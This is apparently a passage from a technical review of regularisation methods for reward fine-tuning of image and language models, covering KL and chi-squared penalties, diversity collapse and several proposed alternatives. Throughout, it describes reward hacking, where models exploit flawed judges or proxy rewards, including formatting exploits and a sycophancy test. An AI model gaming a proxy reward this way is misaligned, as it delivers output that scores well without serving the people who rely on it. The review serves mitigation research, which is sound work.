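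In the four-output example, suppose 70% of starting noises can lead only to the good pictures A and B, and the other 30% only to the bad picture C or the exploit D, with the overall base probabilities unchanged. At β = 1, the penalised optimum produces D 12% of the time, compared with 8% under the Gibbs target. The true reward stays at 0.70, whereas it would rise to 0.79 under the Gibbs target.

The same restriction helps when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.25, the Gibbs target produces D 98% of the time, but here D can't exceed 30%, and the true reward is still 0.70. Training can't move probability from one starting noise to another, which limits both improvement and collapse.

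The bias disappears if the sampling steps add so much fresh noise that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. If they add almost none, σ is close to zero and even a small change in the mean produces a very large divergence. Real samplers fall between these extremes, so the noise schedule affects both the strength of the penalty and where its optimum lies.

### Penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50

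Jena and colleagues tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD1.4) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They took rewards from PickScore and HPSv2, two networks trained to predict which pictures people prefer. They trained the models with DRaFT, which calculates how changing each weight would affect the reward and adjusts the weights to raise it.

The experiments covered eight values of β, the strength of the KL penalty: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each run took four hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so testing every value for both models and both rewards would take 1,024 GPU-hours. The results for one model were little help in choosing β for the other. SDXL produced good pictures at β = 10, but SD1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

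The breakdown is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the base model, which works. At β = 50 the optimum should be almost identical to the base model, so it can't explain the failure. Unstable training is a more likely cause. The large β may have made the weight updates so large that they overshot the base model.

Two details of the method make these values of β hard to interpret. Jena and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions, with equal weight at every step. The exact KL divergence would weight each step according to the noise schedule, so their β differs somewhat from the β in the formula for the Gibbs target. They also describe computing the penalty's gradient only through the last K steps, with K = 1, so the penalty apparently pulled the network directly towards the base model only at the final step. Because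 the network uses the same weights at every step, the penalty would also have changed earlier steps, but only indirectly.

### Early steps and a mismatch of style

Jena and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty sacrifices more reward than it needs to. First, it treats all steps alike, although early steps set the broad composition and later ones add detail. If two training images are a distance m apart, that distance shrinks to √ᾱ × m in their noisy versions, where ᾱ rises from near zero to one as the noise clears. Early on, this distance is small compared with the noise, so the same noisy image could become either picture. Once the noise has fallen well below the distance, the noisy image can effectively become only one of them. They conclude that a penalty meant to preserve variety should be strong early and weak late.

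Their other explanation is "reference mismatch". If people prefer vivid illustrations and the base model makes muted photographs, the penalty discourages the change of style the developer wants. A model that adopted the new style would have a large KL divergence from the base model, even if its subjects and poses varied as much as before.

This also affects how researchers should measure diversity. Jena and colleagues chose 40 complex prompts, generated 50 pictures for each, and compared the results with the base model's pictures using features from an image-recognition network. They used several measures:

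- **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** compares the average and the spread of the features. It is zero if both match.
- **Recall** is roughly the share of the base model's pictures that fall within the region covered by the trained model's pictures.
- **Spectral distance**, which they propose, compares only the spread of the features and ignores shifts and rotations.

A one-dimensional example shows why the choice between FID and spectral distance matters. Suppose the base model's features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one trained model adopts a new style that moves the mean to 1 and keeps the spread, its FID is 1 and its spectral distance is 0. If another loses variety, keeping the mean but halving the standard deviation, its FID is 0.25 and its spectral distance is 0.56. The model that lost variety is therefore closer to the base model by FID but farther from it by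 spectral distance.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues' alternative is Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which combines the base and trained models while generating a picture. At each step the sampler uses

γ × base model's prediction + (1 − γ) × trained model's prediction,

where γ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The base model thus chooses the broad composition, and the reward-trained model finishes the picture. A user can change how γ falls without retraining anything, though the sampler has to run both networks whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

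They compared AIG with the KL penalty and with LoRA scaling, which shrinks the learned weight changes by a constant factor. For each method they plotted reward against diversity over a range of settings. AIG gave the best combinations on every measure for models trained on PickScore, but its advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. Of the two older methods, the KL penalty did worse than LoRA scaling on the PickScore models and better on the HPSv2 models.

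Jena and colleagues also ran a user study in which 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine pictures. The participants found AIG's pictures more varied and of higher quality than DRaFT's, and about as faithful to the prompts. The results changed little when each person was given equal weight. But the study compared AIG only with DRaFT without a penalty, so it supports restraining reward training in some way but doesn't show whether people would prefer AIG to a well-tuned KL penalty.

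AIG assumes that every kind of picture the base model makes has a high-scoring version close by. Jena and colleagues say this is usually true of style but may not be true of the number or position of objects. If the prompt asks for three cats and the base model has laid out two, the later steps can't easily add another, so AIG did little to make images match the prompt. It also doesn't regularise the last steps, which produce the over-saturated textures that reward training often encourages. The method is therefore better suited to preventing diversity collapse than exploits in fine detail.

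*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) tested AIG with a reward for matching the prompt, the kind of task where AIG's assumption may fail. On prompts that were difficult for the base model, such as unusual animal activities, AIG produced high-scoring pictures 17.5% of the time, compared with 78% for the paper's own method, iADD.

iADD starts by training a few steps in the denoising process and gradually increases the number. During training it also drops unpromising partial pictures and makes several continuations of promising ones. Neupane and colleagues argue that training should include the early steps. When they updated five steps chosen from the whole process, the pictures were more varied than when they updated only late steps, at comparable reward.

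This result can be reconciled with Jena and colleagues' view that early steps should stay close to the base model. Training only on late steps also changes the early ones, because all steps share the same weights. Jena and colleagues' own models collapsed even though they computed gradients only through the last step. AIG avoids this by running the original network for the early steps. Lee and colleagues provide another reason to train the early steps. They redesigned several methods to focus more of the training there, and report faster gains in reward with competitive trade-offs between reward and distance from the base model.

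### Less hacking, but slower progress

*GARDO* provides the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can work for images. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two tasks. The OCR task rewarded legible text in the picture, and GenEval rewarded the right objects, colours and positions. The paper then scored the pictures with reward models that training had not optimised, including HPSv3, a newer predictor of human preferences. It measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of pictures in the feature space of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

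| Model | OCR: proxy reward | OCR: HPSv3 | OCR: diversity | GenEval: proxy reward | GenEval: HPSv3 | GenEval: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
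| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the proxy reward rose on both tasks while HPSv3 fell below the base model's level. This is proxy exploitation if HPSv3 stands in for the true reward. With the penalty, HPSv3 rose slightly above the base model's level and diversity stayed almost unchanged, so the penalty prevented both kinds of reward hacking here. But after the same number of training steps, the proxy reward with the penalty was 6 points lower on OCR and 13 points lower on GenEval than without it.

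GARDO tries to avoid this loss by penalising only suspicious pictures. It applies the KL penalty to pictures that the proxy ranks much higher within a batch than two other reward models do, which is about 10% of pictures. GARDO also periodically replaces the base model with a recent copy of the trained model, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

With these changes, GARDO reached the same proxy reward as training without a penalty. But the selective penalty protected quality and variety less well than the ordinary one. Without the diversity bonus, GARDO's diversity on GenEval was 19.98, compared with 21.73 for the ordinary penalty, so the bonus accounts for much of the final result. GARDO also scored lower than the ordinary penalty on HPSv3 in both tasks. (It did well on two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, but those are the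 models it uses to identify suspicious pictures, so they aren't fully independent tests.)

*GARDO* argues for replacing the base model partly because a rare picture stays rare under the KL-regularised optimum even if it earns the same reward as a common one. In theory, however, replacement doesn't change the ratio between equally rewarded outputs, as with language models, though it may help training to continue.

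A further test shows that a penalty can slow progress on the proxy with little effect on a related task. The researchers trained the model to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten. Without a penalty, accuracy was 77% on the trained range and 28% on ten objects. At β = 0.01, the figures were 56% and 27%. Increasing β to 0.04 lowered them to 41% and 9%. GARDO matched the 77% on the trained range and reached 38% on ten objects.

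The KL divergence can also limit the size of each update instead of the distance from the base model. Most GRPO methods limit updates using the ratio of a sampled step's likelihood under the new version of the model to its likelihood under the old one. Ping and colleagues show that this ratio is very noisy in image models. If the true divergence between the two versions is 0.02 nats, the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.02 but has a standard deviation of 0.2. Their method uses the exact divergence, and blocks an update only if the divergence is already over the limit and the update would increase it. They report higher rewards, less drift and less loss of the model's original abilities than with the usual limit. This result supports using KL to control training, but it isn't evidence for the penalty itself, because many small updates can still take a model far from its base.

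Any per-step penalty also relies on the base network's predictions for the noisy images that the trained model produces. If those images are unlike the base network's training data, its predictions may be poor, and staying close to them guarantees little. A developer could instead use forward KL on real images, which roughly means continuing ordinary diffusion training alongside the reward training. The penalty would then use data that the trained model can't affect. But forward KL only weakly limits rare exploits, as the four-output example showed.

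### Why diversity can collapse while entropy stays constant

Developers often watch entropy to detect a loss of variety in language models. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't work for flow models. Each generation step samples from a normal distribution, whose entropy depends only on its standard deviation. The noise schedule fixes the standard deviation, so training can change only the mean. The entropy of the whole path from noise to picture therefore stays exactly the same, however similar the finished pictures become.

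This is possible because

entropy of the route = entropy of the finished picture + average entropy of the routes to that picture.

If the total stays constant while the pictures become less varied, a wider range of routes must lead to each picture. There is still noise at every step, but the network increasingly steers it towards the same result.

With a fixed noise schedule, each step's entropy is constant, so the KL penalty's entropy bonus is the same for every model and has no effect on training. The penalty can still preserve variety, but only by keeping each step's mean near the base model's.

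Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.dev with PickScore as the reward and generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. They measured the average distance between the pictures' features in DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3. They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different pictures a set contains. For 100 pictures, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they are all completely different.

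| Training | PickScore | DINO distance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With a KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| With a perceptual entropy bonus | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The ordinary entropy bonus did not improve diversity, as the theory predicts. The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost diversity but eliminated more than half of the gain in reward.

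The last row is one version of Tan and colleagues' method. At each step, the method passes the noisy image through a vision network and rewards the model if random noise still changes what the network detects. This version used PickScore's image encoder as that network, so the DINO measures in the table are a reasonably independent test. The resulting images scored slightly higher on PickScore than the KL-penalised model's and were more varied than the base model's.

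Tan and colleagues attribute the original collapse to the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL, but their own derivation suggests a simpler explanation. Each update trains the model toward its current distribution multiplied by an exponential of the advantage. These exponentials multiply over repeated updates, so without a penalty, small differences in reward can eventually outweigh everything else. This would happen even if the model matched each target exactly, in which case the direction of the KL divergence would make no difference.

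### Comparisons at equal reward

A model that has barely changed will usually produce more varied images than one with a much higher reward, so a fair comparison must hold reward fixed and compare diversity, or hold diversity fixed and compare reward. The experiments in *GARDO* and by Tan and colleagues don't compare training with and without the KL penalty in this way, but we can still look at how much of the reward gain the penalty kept and how much of the diversity loss remained.

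| Experiment | Reward gain kept with the penalty | Diversity loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GARDO, OCR | 82% | 21% |
| GARDO, GenEval | 58% | 2% |
| Tan and colleagues, PickScore | 41% | 56% |

The penalty's benefits outweighed its drawbacks in the *GARDO* experiments, but in Tan and colleagues' experiment it did worse than a crude alternative. Answering each request with the unpenalised model 41% of the time and with the base model otherwise would give the same average PickScore as the KL-penalised model. If the DINO measure averages the distances between pairs of pictures, this mixture would score at least 0.63, because pictures from different models are on average at least as far apart as pictures from the same model. The KL-penalised model scored 0.61.

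The type of reward may explain part of the difference. OCR and GenEval score pictures by rules, so many different pictures can get full marks, and the Gibbs target keeps these pictures in the same proportions relative to each other as the base model does. PickScore gives almost every picture a different score, so the target favours some good pictures over others. But the experiments also used different base models, values of β and ways of scaling the reward, so this explanation needs a direct test.

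Neupane and colleagues compared methods at similar diversity and at similar reward. They mainly measured diversity with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier clearly recognises something in each picture and recognises different things across the set. With the Inception Score held at about 1.28, iADD's images matched their prompts better than those from DDPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models. In tests of iADD's components at comparable reward, the full method produced more diverse images than the partial versions.

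They also trained a model to arrange furniture in three-dimensional rooms, with a reward for placing a television stand opposite a bed. When all methods reached the same reward, the collision rate between pieces of furniture was 63% for DDPO and 59% for iADD, compared with 54% for the untrained model. Methods with equal proxy rewards can therefore do different amounts of damage to things the reward doesn't measure. These comparisons don't include DDPO with a KL penalty, so they don't show whether iADD is better than using one.

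Comparing methods at equal reward doesn't show which is more diverse if the diversity measures disagree. Neupane and colleagues also used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, averaged over pairs of pictures for the same prompt. Two existing methods, DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO, had almost the same reward, at 0.389 and 0.385. BranchGRPO was more diverse by the Inception Score (1.292 against 1.275) but less diverse by LPIPS (0.745 against 0.762). A set of dogs in different poses and settings can have a high LPIPS and a low Inception Score because the classifier gives them all the same label. LPIPS can also count differences in texture that few users would care about.

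The most useful missing comparison for the KL penalty is with stopping early. *GARDO* reports results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval, when the model scored 0.94 without the penalty and 0.81 with it. The unpenalised model must have passed 0.81 earlier in training. If its pictures were then as good and as varied as the penalised model's, stopping there would have given the same benefit with less computation.

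## Whether other regularisers or rewards do better

If KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance, replacing it should help. Researchers have proposed replacements to address both kinds of reward hacking. Methods meant to prevent proxy exploitation often make rare outputs harder to reach, but those meant to prevent diversity collapse often increase the reward for them.

### Chi-squared penalties

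KL divergence penalises rare outputs only lightly because of its logarithm, which the chi-squared divergence drops:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π₀(y) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained model, of how many times likelier training has made each output, minus one. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 1% of probability onto outputs with a base probability of 1 in 100 million gave a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. For the next, more extreme shift in that example, the KL divergence falls while the chi-squared divergence rises to a million, so larger errors no longer incur a smaller penalty.

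In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) apply this idea to learning from a fixed set of human preferences. They argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting in this setting, and change one line of DPO so that it also regularises with chi-squared divergence. Their guarantee depends on "single-policy concentrability", meaning that the data need to cover one good model well, not every model that training could produce. The method limits the damage from having too few comparisons, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share, because more data would only reproduce that bias more exactly.

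Laidlaw and colleagues address flawed rewards directly. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the base model's outputs, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under the base model. They prove that

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √χ² ) / c.

This follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error's standard deviation is √(1 − c²) times the proxy's, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no model can gain more from the error than √χ² times the error's standard deviation. The result requires a positive correlation, but not the independent, light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues assumed. It also suggests a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the error's standard deviation.

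In the four-output example, c is 0.81 and λ is about 0.29. The model that maximises the penalised reward produces A or B 93% of the time, D 7% of the time and C never. Its true reward is 0.93, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.88. No KL penalty achieves a true reward above about 0.80.

However, a developer would have to estimate c from a sample that could miss rare exploits, as when estimating σ for the square-root bound. If D didn't appear in the sample, the proxy and true rewards would agree perfectly there, c would seem to be 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

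The guarantee is also hard to apply to long answers. The chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a language model that has moved 10 nats from its base has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. At c = 0.81, the guarantee would require a proxy gain of about 86 standard deviations. With a more realistic gain of two standard deviations, it can apply only if the KL divergence of the whole answer is below about 2.6 nats. The penalty may still work far beyond that point, but the theorem would not explain why.

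Laidlaw and colleagues vary both the divergence and whether it compares individual actions or visit counts. The table shows these changes separately, giving the median true reward over five runs at each penalty's best strength. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visit counts | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
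| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visit counts. Chi-squared divergence made a large difference only in tomato watering, a small grid world. In the pandemic simulator, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when the penalty compared the states visited but not the actions. For the language model, chi-squared led by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs varied less. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Chi-squared therefore has a practical advantage, because it seemed to work over a wider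 range of strengths.

Penalising visit counts requires training a second network, a discriminator that learns to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The discriminator is unnecessary for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because its answer probabilities are already available.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty starts from one proxy and subtracts a safety margin. Liu and colleagues, in their work on robust optimisation, consider every reward function that has correlation c with the proxy, and look for the policy whose result is best under the least favourable of them. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain is

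c g − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² matters because part of the policy's movement away from the base is what raised the proxy, and only the rest can go towards exploiting errors.

This bound is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues', but both are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − c²) × √χ². The two bounds therefore certify the same policies as improvements, but the robust one guarantees a higher true reward for each. In the four-output example, the robust bound for the model that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty selects is 0.93, which equals that model's true reward. The policy that maximises the robust bound produces D only 4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.96.

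Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, in five environments. Their method's worst-case rewards were consistently higher, which is expected because it optimises them. Its average reward was also higher and less variable over a large range of correlations between proxy and true reward, which is more informative. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and fuel use. This assumption makes the worst case less extreme and lets developers see which features the policy is vulnerable to.

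The method still needs a value for c and accurate estimates of visit counts. It also treats anything the base policy never does as potentially disastrous, because correlations measured on the base policy's behaviour don't limit the reward there. This caution is sensible for avoiding exploits, but it also rules out new solutions.

### Flat rewards instead of familiar outputs

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues use gradient regularisation instead of penalising distance from the base model. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For instance, a language model judge might give a wrong answer a high score only because of its formatting. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, an abrupt change in the score must be a mistake.

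They therefore maximise

expected proxy reward − γ × (length of its gradient)²,

where the gradient is with respect to the network's weights and γ sets the penalty's strength. A long gradient means that small changes in the weights change the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate its effect, they compute the gradient, take a small step along it, and compute the gradient again. This adds a second gradient calculation to each update, but the method doesn't need the base model.

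The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and a meaningful distance between actions, which is hard to define for text. The researchers also say they haven't shown that the method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. This gap could be serious, because a reward model that overrates every long answer by about the same amount creates such a flat region.

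In the four-output example, if each output has its own adjustable number, the gradient is zero for any model that always gives the same output. This includes a model that always produces D, so the pure exploit still has the highest penalised objective. Gradient regularisation can help only by changing the path that training takes, or because a real network shares its weights among many outputs.

The experiments are encouraging despite this. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned school mathematics from the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. Without regularisation, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and its true reward collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues also report that it achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty when GPT judged the answers, and reduced the model's excessive focus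 on format when a rule-based reward scored mathematics. They found that resetting the base model also leads to flatter regions, which might partly explain why resets helped NVIDIA's training run.

### Repairing the reward where training will look

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. In its setting, a developer can afford expert labels for a limited number of outputs and uses them to correct an automated judge before training. Developers usually label samples from the base model, but these seldom include the outputs on which the judge is badly wrong.

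In the four-output example, ten samples have a 10% chance of including D if they come from the base model, and a 99.6% chance if they come from the Gibbs target at β = 0.5, which produces D 42% of the time. So it makes sense to look at what an optimised model would do. But correcting one exploit can lead training to favour another, so Dandapanthula and colleagues also cover models that training might produce after the correction. For each output, they take its highest probability under any reward within a set distance of the current judge, then rescale these values to sum to one. They call the resulting distribution the envelope.

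They prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

C × V / (2β),

where V is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution. C is the largest factor by which any output could be more common in one of the possible trained models than among the labelled samples. The envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

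Their simplified model shows how many labels this can save. Suppose 100 different exploits together make up 1% of the base model's outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the output labelled. Labelling about 1,540 outputs sampled from the envelope would be enough to find every exploit with 95% probability. After labelling 7,000 outputs from the base model, there is a 95% chance that the trained model will still produce exploits at least a tenth of the time. If the exploits were ten times rarer, the number of labels needed would be ten times larger for the base model and unchanged for the envelope.

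The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close enough to the judge, which the researchers admit developers typically can't verify. One way to sample is to generate answers from a model already optimised against the flawed judge and keep the rarer ones more often, but this can mean discarding a great many answers. The alternative requires training a separate model with a bonus for rare answers.

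In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with base-model samples left the reward hacking in place, but using envelope samples reduced the hacking. This is the only method so far that adds information about the true reward. It doesn't address diversity, because the training target is still a Gibbs distribution.

### Making all good outputs equally likely

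GX-Chen and colleagues accept the KL penalty and change the reward so that the optimum is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the ratio formula. The developer picks a threshold τ above which an output counts as good, and an anchor z, the good output with the highest base probability. The new reward is

- r(y) if r(y) is below τ,
- r(z) + β ln( π₀(z)/π₀(y) ) if r(y) is at least τ.

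Substituting the second line into the Gibbs target cancels π₀(y), so every good output ends up with the same probability, proportional to π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β).

In the four-output example without the exploit, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward becomes 1 + β ln(0.50/0.20), or 1 + 0.92β. At β = 1, the target produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produces A and B almost exactly half the time each.

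GX-Chen and colleagues choose the anchor from each batch of samples, and when they don't know the reward's range, they set τ at a high percentile of the batch's rewards. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because training with a KL penalty already computes the base probabilities. In their simulations, ordinary training heavily favoured the region that the base model already covered, whereas MARA spread probability evenly over all the high-reward regions with either direction of KL.

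GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on language models, with both verifiable and learned rewards, and on a chemical language model that designs molecules. They report greater diversity in both settings "with no loss in quality", although the models received no explicit reward for diversity.

MARA's exact target suits molecules better than long texts, because it makes individual texts equally likely, rather than ideas or methods. A test that checks only the final answer will accept clear solutions, but also far more rambling ones that end with the right number. The target doesn't keep the base model's preference for readable writing among accepted texts, so the rambling solutions would dominate. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. A real training run may never reach the target, in which case MARA's success depends partly on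 falling short of it.

The incentive can also be small. At β = 0.001, B's reward is only 0.0009 higher than A's, far less than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation might magnify that small difference once every answer in a group is correct.

### Matching a chosen distribution

Another way to protect variety is to choose a target distribution and train the model towards it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski et al., 2025) uses a filtered version of the base model as the target, which discards the base model's wrong answers and keeps its correct ones in their original proportions. Reverse KL can't measure the distance to this target because, as Dymetman explains, it is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer, and every standard language model occasionally does.

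Kruszewski and colleagues use a family called α-divergences instead. With p for the filtered model, these can be written as

D(π, p) = ( 1 − Σ p(y)^(1−α) π(y)^α ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

The divergence becomes the forward KL as α approaches 0, which preserves more variety but allows more mistakes. As α increases towards 1, it penalises wrong answers more heavily and approaches the reverse KL.

In Dymetman's five-output example, a weak KL penalty favours the lopsided model over the slightly less accurate near copy of the filtered model. Forward KL to the filtered model favours the near copy, which is only 0.07 nats away, compared with 0.91 for the lopsided model. The near copy remains favoured until α reaches about 0.92. So α directly controls how much accuracy to give up for variety, which β doesn't do when a network can't match its target.

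The method needs many samples on hard problems. To calculate an answer's probability under the filtered model, a developer must know how often the base model is right on that problem. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, even a rough estimate takes several thousand samples.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) still penalises distance from the base model, but replaces the reverse KL with other f-divergences, which have the form Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)) for some convex function f. The recommended version of its method, DPH-RL, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two models from an equal mixture of them. One form of the method uses answers the base model generated in advance, so developers don't need to run that model during training. According to the paper, DPH-RL reduces the loss of diversity and the forgetting of earlier skills, and uses about as much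 compute as GRPO.

A different f-divergence can't make B catch up with A, however. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives

f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) = (r(y) − Λ)/β,

where Λ is the same for every output. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) therefore depends only on the reward, and outputs with equal rewards keep their base proportions. So chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon share this limitation with both directions of KL. If DPH-RL preserves more variety, the likely reason is that it gets training closer to an optimum of this kind. A penalty calculated from the trained model's own samples has no effect on an answer that has stopped appearing, whereas a penalty calculated from stored base answers still includes it. The paper names the corresponding weakness: on harder problems, the base model has few good answers to preserve.

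In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose DMPO, which gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is now a temperature. It adds the squared difference between these target shares and the model's own to the GRPO loss. They tested it on problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal, and scored solutions against those of specialised solvers. DMPO scored 43.9% against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems were given as images. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%.

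These gains in quality fit the idea that variety helps a model explore during training, but they don't measure how varied the trained model is. Li and colleagues also claim that a perfect match would make each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward/α). But DMPO calculates the model's shares from the average log probability per token, to avoid penalising long answers. For answers of 100 tokens, a perfect match would therefore make the probability proportional to exp(100 × reward/α), which greatly exaggerates differences in reward. Equally rewarded answers of the same length would still become equally likely, as long as they appeared in the same group.

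Sinha and colleagues' method divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which doesn't work for pictures because two are almost never identical. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by converting each output into a list of features and dividing its reward by the number of similar outputs in its group, counting closer ones more heavily. If seven of eight pictures are nearly the same and all eight score 1, the seven get about 0.14 each and the other gets 1.

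They tested DARS on a task in which a policy moves around a square with four equally high reward peaks.

| Method | Share of runs ending near each peak | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 6.96 |
| DARS with GRPO | 25%, 25%, 26%, 24% | 4.59 |
| GFlowNet | 32%, 19%, 29%, 21% | 3.44 |

A GFlowNet is trained to sample outputs in proportion to their reward. DARS divided its probability among the peaks more evenly, but its average reward was a third lower than GRPO's. Some of that loss comes from the goal of sampling in proportion to reward. The peaks have a height of about 7.07, but a perfect reward-proportional sampler would average only about 3.5, because many of its samples would fall on the slopes. A model that sampled the tops of the four peaks equally often would be just as varied in the sense that matters here, with almost no loss of reward.

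In a more realistic test, a language model learned to rewrite prompts for a fixed image generator. Shekhawat and colleagues report more varied prompts and pictures that still matched the original request well. The method adds little computation because it only compares outputs within a group, but the developer has to choose which features to compare and how close two outputs must be to count as similar.

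### Whether one method can prevent both failures

The next table applies several of these targets to the four-output example. In one column, the proxy wrongly gives D the same score as the good answers. In the other, D has its original score of 3.

| Target | A's probability divided by B's | True reward if D scores 1 | True reward if D scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
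| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.99 | Nearly 0 |
| Chi-squared penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues' strength | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Filtered model, keeping scores of at least 1 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 and τ = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Proportional to reward | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The targets that make A and B equally likely all have a lower true reward than the base model. MARA limits D to a third of outputs when D scores 3, because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. But it promotes both B and D because they score well and the base model rarely produces them. If D scores only 1, the filtered model produces it 1.4% of the time and MARA 33% of the time.

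A stronger KL penalty doesn't help MARA. The bonus for rare outputs grows with β, so the true reward falls from 0.67 to 0.56 as β increases without limit. Sinha and colleagues suggest combining their own rescaled reward with a KL penalty, which would then only keep the model close to its base. In the example, dividing each output's reward by its base probability gives scores of 2 for A, 5 for B and 300 for D. This lowers the correlation with the true reward from 0.81 to about −0.11, so even a very strong penalty leaves the true reward slightly below the base model's.

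Chi-squared penalties come closer than KL penalties to both preventing reward hacking and preserving diversity. Suppose two good answers score 1 and 0.9, each has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, and everything else scores 0. With a penalty of βχ² and β = 0.001, the optimum gives the good answers probabilities of 50% and 45%. With a KL penalty and the same β, the optimum would practically always produce the better one. The chi-squared optimum is more varied because an output's probability grows linearly with its reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

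But if there is also an exploit that scores 3 and is just as rare, it takes all the probability at the same β. A penalty strong enough to stop it would also hold back the two good answers, because the penalty depends only on probabilities and all three have the same base probability. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related trade-off in training with verifiable rewards, where weakening the pull towards the base model can improve pass@k but often leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1. Jensen–Shannon divergence carries this risk because it can never exceed 0.69 nats. Under this penalty, always producing D scores higher than the unchanged base model at any β below about 3.4, compared with 0.49 for the reverse KL.

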